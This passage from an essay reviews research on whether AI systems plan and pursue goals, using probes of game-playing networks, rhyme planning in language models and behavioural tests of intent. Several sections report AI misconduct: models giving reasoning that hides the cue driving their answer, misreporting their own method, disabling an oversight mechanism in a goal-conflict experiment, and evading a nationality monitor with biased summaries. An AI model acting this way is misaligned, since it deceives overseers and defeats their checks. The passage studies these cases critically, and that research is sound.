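| Box's path | Trained probes | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's path | Random probes | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results with random probes varied widely between probes, but the trained probes clearly did better. The recorded activity therefore helps determine what the network does over a whole level. In this respect the evidence is stronger than the place-cell recordings from rats, where a recorded path to the goal might have resulted from a decision the rat had already made.

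The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a decoded path ran into a problem and then changed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supplied much of the missing evidence by working out how a Sokoban network builds a path.

The network stores its plan in channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Connections between the channels copy these numbers from one square to the next in the direction of the push. The connections therefore encode where a push leaves the box, which is part of a model of the game. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Where a path hits a wall, the network produces negative values, which spread back along the path and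 erase it so that another can take its place.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by repeatedly wiping the memory of the 59 channels they had identified as holding the plan. The network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

They also built a level on which a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both paths appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the paths suppress each other, both stayed active. In a separate experiment, they got the network to take the longer of two paths. Together these results come close to what Sourbut's scheme would require for deliberation, because they show separate candidate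 paths and a way to change which one the network takes.

This deliberation is peculiar, though, because the plan channels keep no record of how long a path is, although training penalised every step. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to join a box to a target. The researchers could therefore make it choose badly by interfering with which path connected first. They could also make it plan further by strengthening the connections that extend paths. The network had learned on boards ten squares wide, but with this change it solved a level forty squares wide.

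Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and they couldn't interpret 21 channels. But they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. It is now hard to argue that this network merely reacts to the board.

The network learned by a "model-free" method, but what it learned includes part of a model. In the dispute about the ravens, foresight and learning from reward were rival explanations. Learning from reward can produce a system that looks ahead, so a long history of reward doesn't show that an animal is not planning. The comparison has limits, since Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million moves, far more practice than any raven gets.

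### Looking ahead in a single pass

The Sokoban network can refine its plan over many steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that chooses a chess move in a single pass. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines it with a search through future positions. The researchers studied the network without this search. On its own, it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

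They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White's rook then goes to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows, so a network that looks ahead should have some record of h4 before it chooses the knight move.

The network keeps separate activity for each square, which makes this idea easy to test. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. Copying the activity for the square of the later move, such as h4, reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. If the network had given that move a probability of 50 per cent, the new probability would be:

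1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

Other squares mattered much less. Excluding the first move's square and the one the researchers had changed, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found that one component of the network often carries this information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. They set a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 18 per cent or less. They then trained a probe to identify the square of the later move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

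These experiments are good evidence that the network uses information about its own move after next. They don't show that it compares several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help. The network also trained on moves that an earlier version selected by searching, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position. The paper also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

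A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the solution and then lose it, and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. Similarly, the professor knows that an entrance is closed and walks up to it anyway. A single move, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether a system planned.

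### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, which seems to do little to encourage planning further ahead. When Anthropic researchers began studying how the company's model Claude writes rhyming verse, they guessed that it wrote word by word, with little planning.

In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when it had selected the rhyme, they used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written a word of its reply.

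The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point. The model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. When the team added features for an unrelated word, such as "green", the model wrote a line ending in that word in 70 per cent of attempts across 25 poems. Such interventions had an effect only when made at the line break.

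The change in the middle of the line is the crucial part of the result because it shows that the intended word influenced the words before it. A model that began the line at random and looked for a rhyme only at the end would not be expected to drop "like a starving" when it lost "rabbit". But the team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise.

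Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method to look for the same ability in 23 models with publicly available weights (1 to 32 billion each). To move a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activity separately over lines ending in the first sound and lines ending in the second. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at one point near the end of the opening line.

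In one example, a Google model had rhymed "wing" with the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The method worked on every type of model tested, though less well on those that already rhymed badly. A similar change at the end of a question altered the model's answer and could affect whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

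Maar and colleagues also took lines that the models had written normally, removed the opening line and the last word, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. The models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models and begins at about a billion weights, which is probably too strong. In some cases, they changed the model's activity at the last word of the opening line. Changing how a model represents "wing" may simply change the sound it has to rhyme with, which is closer to changing the stimulus than to changing a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from three of the same developers at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break,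 more clearly in the larger models. But when they swapped that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

The two findings are compatible. Maar and colleagues added an enlarged signal wherever it had the most effect, which can show that a model is able to use such information, whereas Ma and Rui's test is closer to showing what a model normally depends on. Some language models clearly choose a rhyme in advance, but it is uncertain how many do, and a line of verse is only several words long.

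### Reasoning on the page

Developers now train many language models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues compare this with the "think aloud" method in psychology, in which people say what they are thinking as they solve a problem.

Suppose a model has to repair a program that crashes when a customer leaves the name field empty. The model might write that it could store a blank name, that this would produce invoices without a name, and that it should make the field compulsory instead. This text contains two candidate fixes, a prediction about one of them and a comparison. Each later pass takes the text as input, so the model can also return to an early step and correct it, which it can't do within a single pass. Bush and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, came to correct itself in this way.

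Some developers divide planning between several calls to a model. Liu and colleagues describe a planner by Webb and colleagues in which separate modules break up a task, propose actions, predict the state each action would lead to, evaluate that state and check for errors. A search procedure then selects an action. The designers wrote this procedure, so researchers can tell that the system plans without using a probe.

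It is less clear that a single chain of written reasoning produces the model's answer, as it appears to. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could push models towards wrong answers with irrelevant cues. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was the first option. The models then often favoured the first option on a new question and wrote plausible reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern. Later work found similar behaviour in models trained specifically to reason.

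In these cases the model seems to have been working towards a particular answer before it wrote the reasoning. Maar and colleagues count this as a form of planning, because an answer the model has not yet written shapes the words that lead to it, as "rabbit" did. If they are right, the model plans its text but doesn't deliberate about the question. A person who makes up her mind and then looks for arguments does something similar.

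A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

To find out whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, it is better to change the steps than to read them. If the answer depends on them, it should change when someone inserts a mistake or cuts the reasoning short. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2023 and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task. That makes sense, because a model has little need for the text when it can answer in one pass. When a problem takes more steps than one pass allows, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. Written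 reasoning is therefore most likely to be real deliberation on problems that the model could not have solved without it.

### What success on long tasks measures

Language models did poorly on early tests of planning. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues asked models for sequences of moves that would, for example, rearrange a stack of blocks, and many of the plans didn't work. Critics took such failures as evidence that language models can't plan. The results were sound, but developers have long since replaced the models tested. The failures were also never good evidence about whether the models were planning, because a system can plan and still produce plans that don't work.

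METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's performance by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower limit. These hours are human working time, and a model may take far more or far less.

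Even so, a system that lost track of its task after a few steps could not complete many tasks of this length. Claims that language models can produce only short, disconnected responses are out of date.

But the length of a task doesn't show how a model completed it. Three agents might each make a repair to a large program that would take a person two days. The first predicts how each change will affect the rest of the code and makes the changes in a sensible order. The second has seen a very similar repair in its training data and reproduces it. The third tries hundreds of plausible changes, running the program's tests after each one and undoing it if they fail. All three would get the same score, although only the first has to foresee what its changes will do. The third resembles Thorndike's cats, except that it can make its attempts very quickly and usually undo its mistakes.

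Real agents probably mix these methods. Their logs provide some clues, since an agent that avoids a harmful change before running any test has relied on something other than trial and error. It might have predicted the harm or remembered a similar case. An experimenter could also edit the agent's written plan halfway through a task, for instance by swapping two steps or removing one. If the agent then followed the altered plan, the plan would be guiding its work, as the altered routes guided the Sokoban network. If it carried on as before, something other than the written plan would be guiding it.

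## Tests for goals and intent in AI systems

An agent that repairs a program by trying hundreds of changes and undoing the bad ones may foresee very little, but it still seems to be trying to make the program work. Evidence about planning therefore doesn't settle whether a system has a goal. Researchers have developed separate tests for goals, several of which build on Dennett's intentional stance.

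Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics, as when they predict where a dropped stone will land. From the design stance, they rely on what a thing was built to do, so they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, they assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act reasonably on them. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies the attribution. Crediting the stone with a desire to reach the ground adds nothing, since physics already predicts its fall.

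### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett's idea doesn't specify how useful an attribution has to be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a numerical measure. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming the system pursues that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and then moves one way or the other. To score the mouse, they need to know what a desire for cheese predicts. If it predicted perfect behaviour, a clumsy mouse could not have the goal at all. They therefore consider every level of success, from never reaching the cheese to always reaching it. For each level they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. They call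 the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, because entropy is a measure of randomness. For a single decision, the score is:

score = average of [ln P(choice if pursuing the goal) − ln P(choice by chance)]

The first probability comes from whichever level of success fits the mouse best. The result is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.9, and the score is:

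0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The score can be read as an amount of evidence. If nine of the mouse's ten choices are towards the cheese, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best-fitting prediction as under coin tosses. Scores add up over decisions, so a system that makes many choices can reach a higher total without pursuing its goal any more consistently. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it cares about cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

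### Telling a reflex from a pursuit

Now suppose that a second mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. The same formula gives these scores for the goal of getting cheese:

| How often the cheese is on the left | Mouse that follows the cheese 90% of the time | Mouse that always turns left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0.37 | 0.00 |

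If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that turns left by reflex looks more dedicated to finding cheese than a mouse that is actually seeking it. The reflex becomes apparent only when the cheese is moved and the mouse still turns left. A high score in an unchanging environment is therefore no evidence against a reflex, just as a thousand lever presses under unchanging conditions reveal little about why a rat presses.

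The score also depends on which goal the researcher considers. The mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, however often the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score if the goal is defined as performing those responses. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. A low score can be just as misleading if the system is pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

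In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored how goal-directed a simulated agent was as it crossed a grid of 40 squares to reach a corner while wind pushed it towards a cliff. The more random its moves were, the lower it scored. They then made the task easier by adding goal squares. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when a program searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent had been heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one its designers had set.

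MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure covers only the situations in which a system is observed. Two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if their first moves take them into different parts of the environment. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

### Guaranteeing the outcome by other means

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, approach the problem through the reasons for a particular choice. Their basic definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that other act been guaranteed to cause the outcome too:

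value of the act ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the fire costs him 30, so burning the garage is worth 70 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he would do better not to burn it, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still do better to burn the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy her car, even if he knows that he will. Similarly, the dentist predicts pain but intends only to pull the tooth.

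People often have several reasons for one act. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and the charity also signs her up to a newsletter. The full definition lets a researcher guarantee several outcomes together, provided that each is necessary. Alice might keep her money if the first three outcomes were guaranteed anyway. Guaranteeing the newsletter as well would make no difference, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

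This definition refers to what the agent values and believes, which researchers can't observe directly in an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural test, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the definition for a system that makes the best choice under any change to its environment and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

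Ward and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised chewing an aspirin if the user wasn't allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4's first reply was intended to get the user to seek medical help.

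The test has the same logic as contingency degradation. Pressing a lever gains a rat nothing if the pellets are free, and urging someone to call an ambulance achieves nothing if one is already coming. In both cases the outcome keeps its value but no longer depends on the act. However, a rat has to discover the change through experience, while GPT-4 was told about it in an added sentence. That sentence might have changed GPT-4's advice through a link learned in training, even if GPT-4 never represented what its first reply would achieve.

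In another example, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it went on hinting at bananas. The two suggestions are worded very similarly, but only one includes the word GPT-4 was told to elicit. This control makes it less likely that GPT-4 was responding merely to the presence of extra words, although a learned response to the word "banana" could still explain the difference.

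The test also distinguished two programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. The other, trained with coins in many places, did change its route. During the first program's training, a desire for coins and a tendency to run to the right would have produced the same behaviour, much as with the two mice when the cheese is always on the left.

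An example from Ward and colleagues shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, just as giving a rat free food does more than guarantee it food, because it also makes the rat less hungry.

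The test is also permissive. If someone warms a room with a second heater, a thermostat switches off the first one, so it passes the test for intending to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough, but their evidence is a few conversations, which is weak support. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its replies are a poor guide to what current models do. Researchers have tested newer models with more controlled tasks and clearer measures of success.

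### Using the abilities a system has

A weak chess player who tries hard may lose more often than a strong one who barely pays attention. If researchers judge goal-directedness by success, they can mistake a lack of skill for a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

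goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means a model fully uses its abilities, even if these are modest, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 centimetres. If a model's skill at measuring would let it average 16.8 centimetres but its towers average only 16.2, it gains 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over chance and scores about 0.67.

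The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, this is 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce the error to 0.2 centimetres. Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how tall each model's towers would be if it measured equally well during the building task.

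Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the model also had to build the towers step by step while the program occasionally replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not enough to match its full abilities.

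The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, and it differs from plain ability. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect when it only had to build a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out what to build.

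A low score can still have causes other than weak pursuit of the goal. A model might not recognise that a task needs a skill it used in another. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, which makes this explanation less likely. Training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, so they could be pursuing brevity over building a tall tower. The tested models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the program's replies.

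High scores are ambiguous too, because a program that always measured every block 50 times and stacked the two tallest would do extremely well. The test is therefore good evidence of how thoroughly a system uses its abilities for a task, but it can't show whether the system represents the result it is working towards.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with a search for goals and plans inside the model. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The model saw a complete map of a square grid as text and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times, and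 Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the best moves found by a search program.

The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. On open grids every move was optimal, but on the most maze-like ones only two-thirds were.

The researchers then altered the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected any of their measures. A system with a fixed tendency to go right, like the CoinRun program, should have done much worse on some of the altered grids. This is good evidence that the position of the goal guides the model's moves.

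In some other grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so every time and always reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key.

Removing the door works much like Ward and colleagues' test, because it guarantees the open path that the key had provided. The drop from 100 per cent to 17 suggests that the model usually collected the key to get through the door. The remaining 17 per cent looks more like a habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. The model may also have taken the key as a precaution, in which case the detour was a mistake about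 what it needed rather than a habit.

On a third type of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67 per cent of runs. That suggests some attraction to keys, but the route with the key was no longer than the other, so taking it didn't conflict with the goal. The model reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, compared with 76 per cent on matching grids without a key. This difference is too small to mean much with only about 100 pairs of runs.

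### Looking for the goal inside

A model that makes a bad move may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each square held the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open space. Using activity from just before the model began its written reasoning, the better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe identified only 39 per cent on the grids where the better one did best, so the model doesn't seem to store the layout in a simple form.

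The resulting maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal or the model's position, and they showed walls poorly. But even on the largest grids, the most likely squares for the goal and the model's position were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

Arghal and colleagues next compared the model's moves with the imprecise map of the grid decoded from the model itself, and found that about 82 per cent were consistent with it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

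This is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison with chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the goal closer, so even a random move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The agreement was weakest in mazes, at 37 per cent, where fewer moves are right by chance. For most grid sizes, the model's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probes must have missed some of the information the model was using.

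Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using the model's activity from before it reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative for longer sequences, and a probe using it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do this about 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is easy to beat because a route often continues in a straight line.

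The accuracy of the probes' maps also fell after reasoning, from about 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moves from a broad picture of the grid and the route to choosing the next step. Its written reasoning could also hold information that the model no longer needs to keep in the activity they measured.

Probes can find information that a model doesn't use. When researchers changed the plan they had decoded from the Sokoban network, the player took a different route. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing some of their model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position had moved. Changing a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked made no difference. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before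 it gave its move. Replacing all the activity at the grid comes close to showing the model a different grid. The behavioural tests are therefore the stronger evidence, and it is still unproven that the model uses the decoded maps and plans to choose its moves.

The grid experiments also covered only one model in a simple setting. When the researchers hid distant squares until the model came near them, GPT-OSS-20B often backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable OpenAI model, made similar mistakes. Newer systems may do better, but these failures show that a system that succeeds with a full map may still lose track of its goal when it has to explore.

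### Which goal, exactly?

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measurement cannot, in general, determine which of these descriptions is correct, because anyone can add another detail to a goal. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits the researcher's model, not an objective property of the system.

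They also point out that a goal need not be fully represented inside a system. A mouse might reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a probe for a representation of cheese in its brain would find nothing. Different systems could pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

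That experiment is weak evidence against probes like Arghal and colleagues', which read one network's activity as it deals with different grids. The experiment compared the raw weights of hundreds of separately trained networks, which is a very different task, and failure at it doesn't imply that probes of a single network's activity fail too.

The argument about descriptions is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues accept part of it when they say that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. But experiments can rule out many descriptions. If the mouse ignores yellow wax and runs to white cheese, it isn't simply after yellow things. If it loses interest after a meal of other food, hunger is probably part of the explanation. Some descriptions will always remain, as they do for the goals of people and rats, but the choice between them may not affect the prediction someone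 wants to make. Once a researcher has specified the goal and the environment, anyone who does the calculation will get the same score. For example, the mouse that always turns left scores zero for cheese when the cheese moves at random.

The problem is harder when several agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a mistake or a bluff, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Standard versions of these measures don't capture such reasoning because they treat everything around the system, including other agents, as background. Methods that do capture it quickly become too demanding to compute. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that work with people and with one another. Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing how behaviour develops in realistic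 simulations instead. This would provide better evidence about groups, but researchers would still have to decide which patterns of behaviour count as pursuing a goal.

### The lesson of ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use the history of research on ape language as a warning about claims that AI systems are "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea.

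The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded the sessions and analysed them systematically. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mainly repeating those for "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you". A chimpanzee that kept signing for things it wanted until someone handed them over would behave in much the same way. Earlier researchers had recorded impressive moments without checking how often such moments would occur by chance, and had never specified what result would count against their view.

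Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some research on AI. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave models a goal, such as improving public transport, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then came across information that their developers had a conflicting goal, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. The models may have been protecting the goal, following a forceful instruction, or continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested.

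Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, say they want better evidence because the risks deserve to be taken seriously. Their comparison is a fair criticism of anecdotes, but AI researchers, unlike Terrace, can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of the prompt. For example, they could tell the model that its transport plan will go ahead whether or not the oversight mechanism stays in place. If it disabled the mechanism just as often, protecting the plan was probably not its reason.

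The same approach could test explanations of events outside the laboratory. In August 2026 METR inferred a motive for how OpenAI's agents behaved in a security incident, using records of their actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. Such records provide much more evidence than a single anecdote, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced its behaviour. Investigators can check an inferred motive by safely recreating the situation, giving the agents what they seemed to be after, and seeing whether they still behave the same way.

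### Why a dog may be easier than a model

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response using the example of a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a conditioned response is more likely. If it stops, it may be taking account of the owner's beliefs, although it could also have learned that whining fails when the owner has a certain expression.

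Smith and colleagues describe a language model with the same ambiguity. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its bias, or training might have given it a reflex to write harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the matter.

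Language models also play characters readily. If a prompt describes a dishonest stock trader and the model lies, it may be trying to deceive someone or following an instruction to play a part. A prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is not necessarily a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that these problems make it difficult to find even one example that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception.

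Testing for goals is in some ways easier in animals than in language models. A dog needs food, water and rest, and evolution explains why it would want them. Its basic wants also change little from day to day, so a researcher can start with a reasonable guess about what the dog is after and test the details. A language model has no comparable bodily needs, and a few lines of text can give it a new task or character. Training gives it some stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, but researchers have to establish these by experiment.

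A different doubt comes from an example de Wynter used in a 2026 argument, a computer built from the parts of a game. Given enough memory and time, it could in principle run any program that another computer can, including a language model. It would then give the same replies about ambulances and bananas as that model, and get the same score on every test of behaviour described here. This doesn't show that the whole system lacks goals. Many people would find it absurd to say that a collection of game pieces intends anything, but the individual parts of a brain don't intend anything either. Someone who denies that the game computer has goals, whatever it does, must mean something by "goal" that tests of behaviour can't detect.

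## Arguments over whether AI systems are agents

Someone who denies that a computer built from game pieces has goals, however it behaves, needs to say what an agent has that the computer lacks. Philosophers have proposed beliefs and desires, a history of learning, a model of one's own acts, a living body, and goals that nobody else supplied. It helps to test these proposals on a thermostat, a game-playing program, a chatbot that answers a question and stops, and a language model agent that repairs software by running it and reading the results.

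### Learning to act for later results

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the minimum condition that distinguishes agents from other things. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that, in an agent, learning must establish the link between an internal state and an action. Butlin's example is a bird that enters a certain visual state whenever it sees a red pellet. It pecks, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. A thermostat also has an internal state that corresponds to cold, but its maker connected that state to the heating, so it is not an agent on Dretske's theory.

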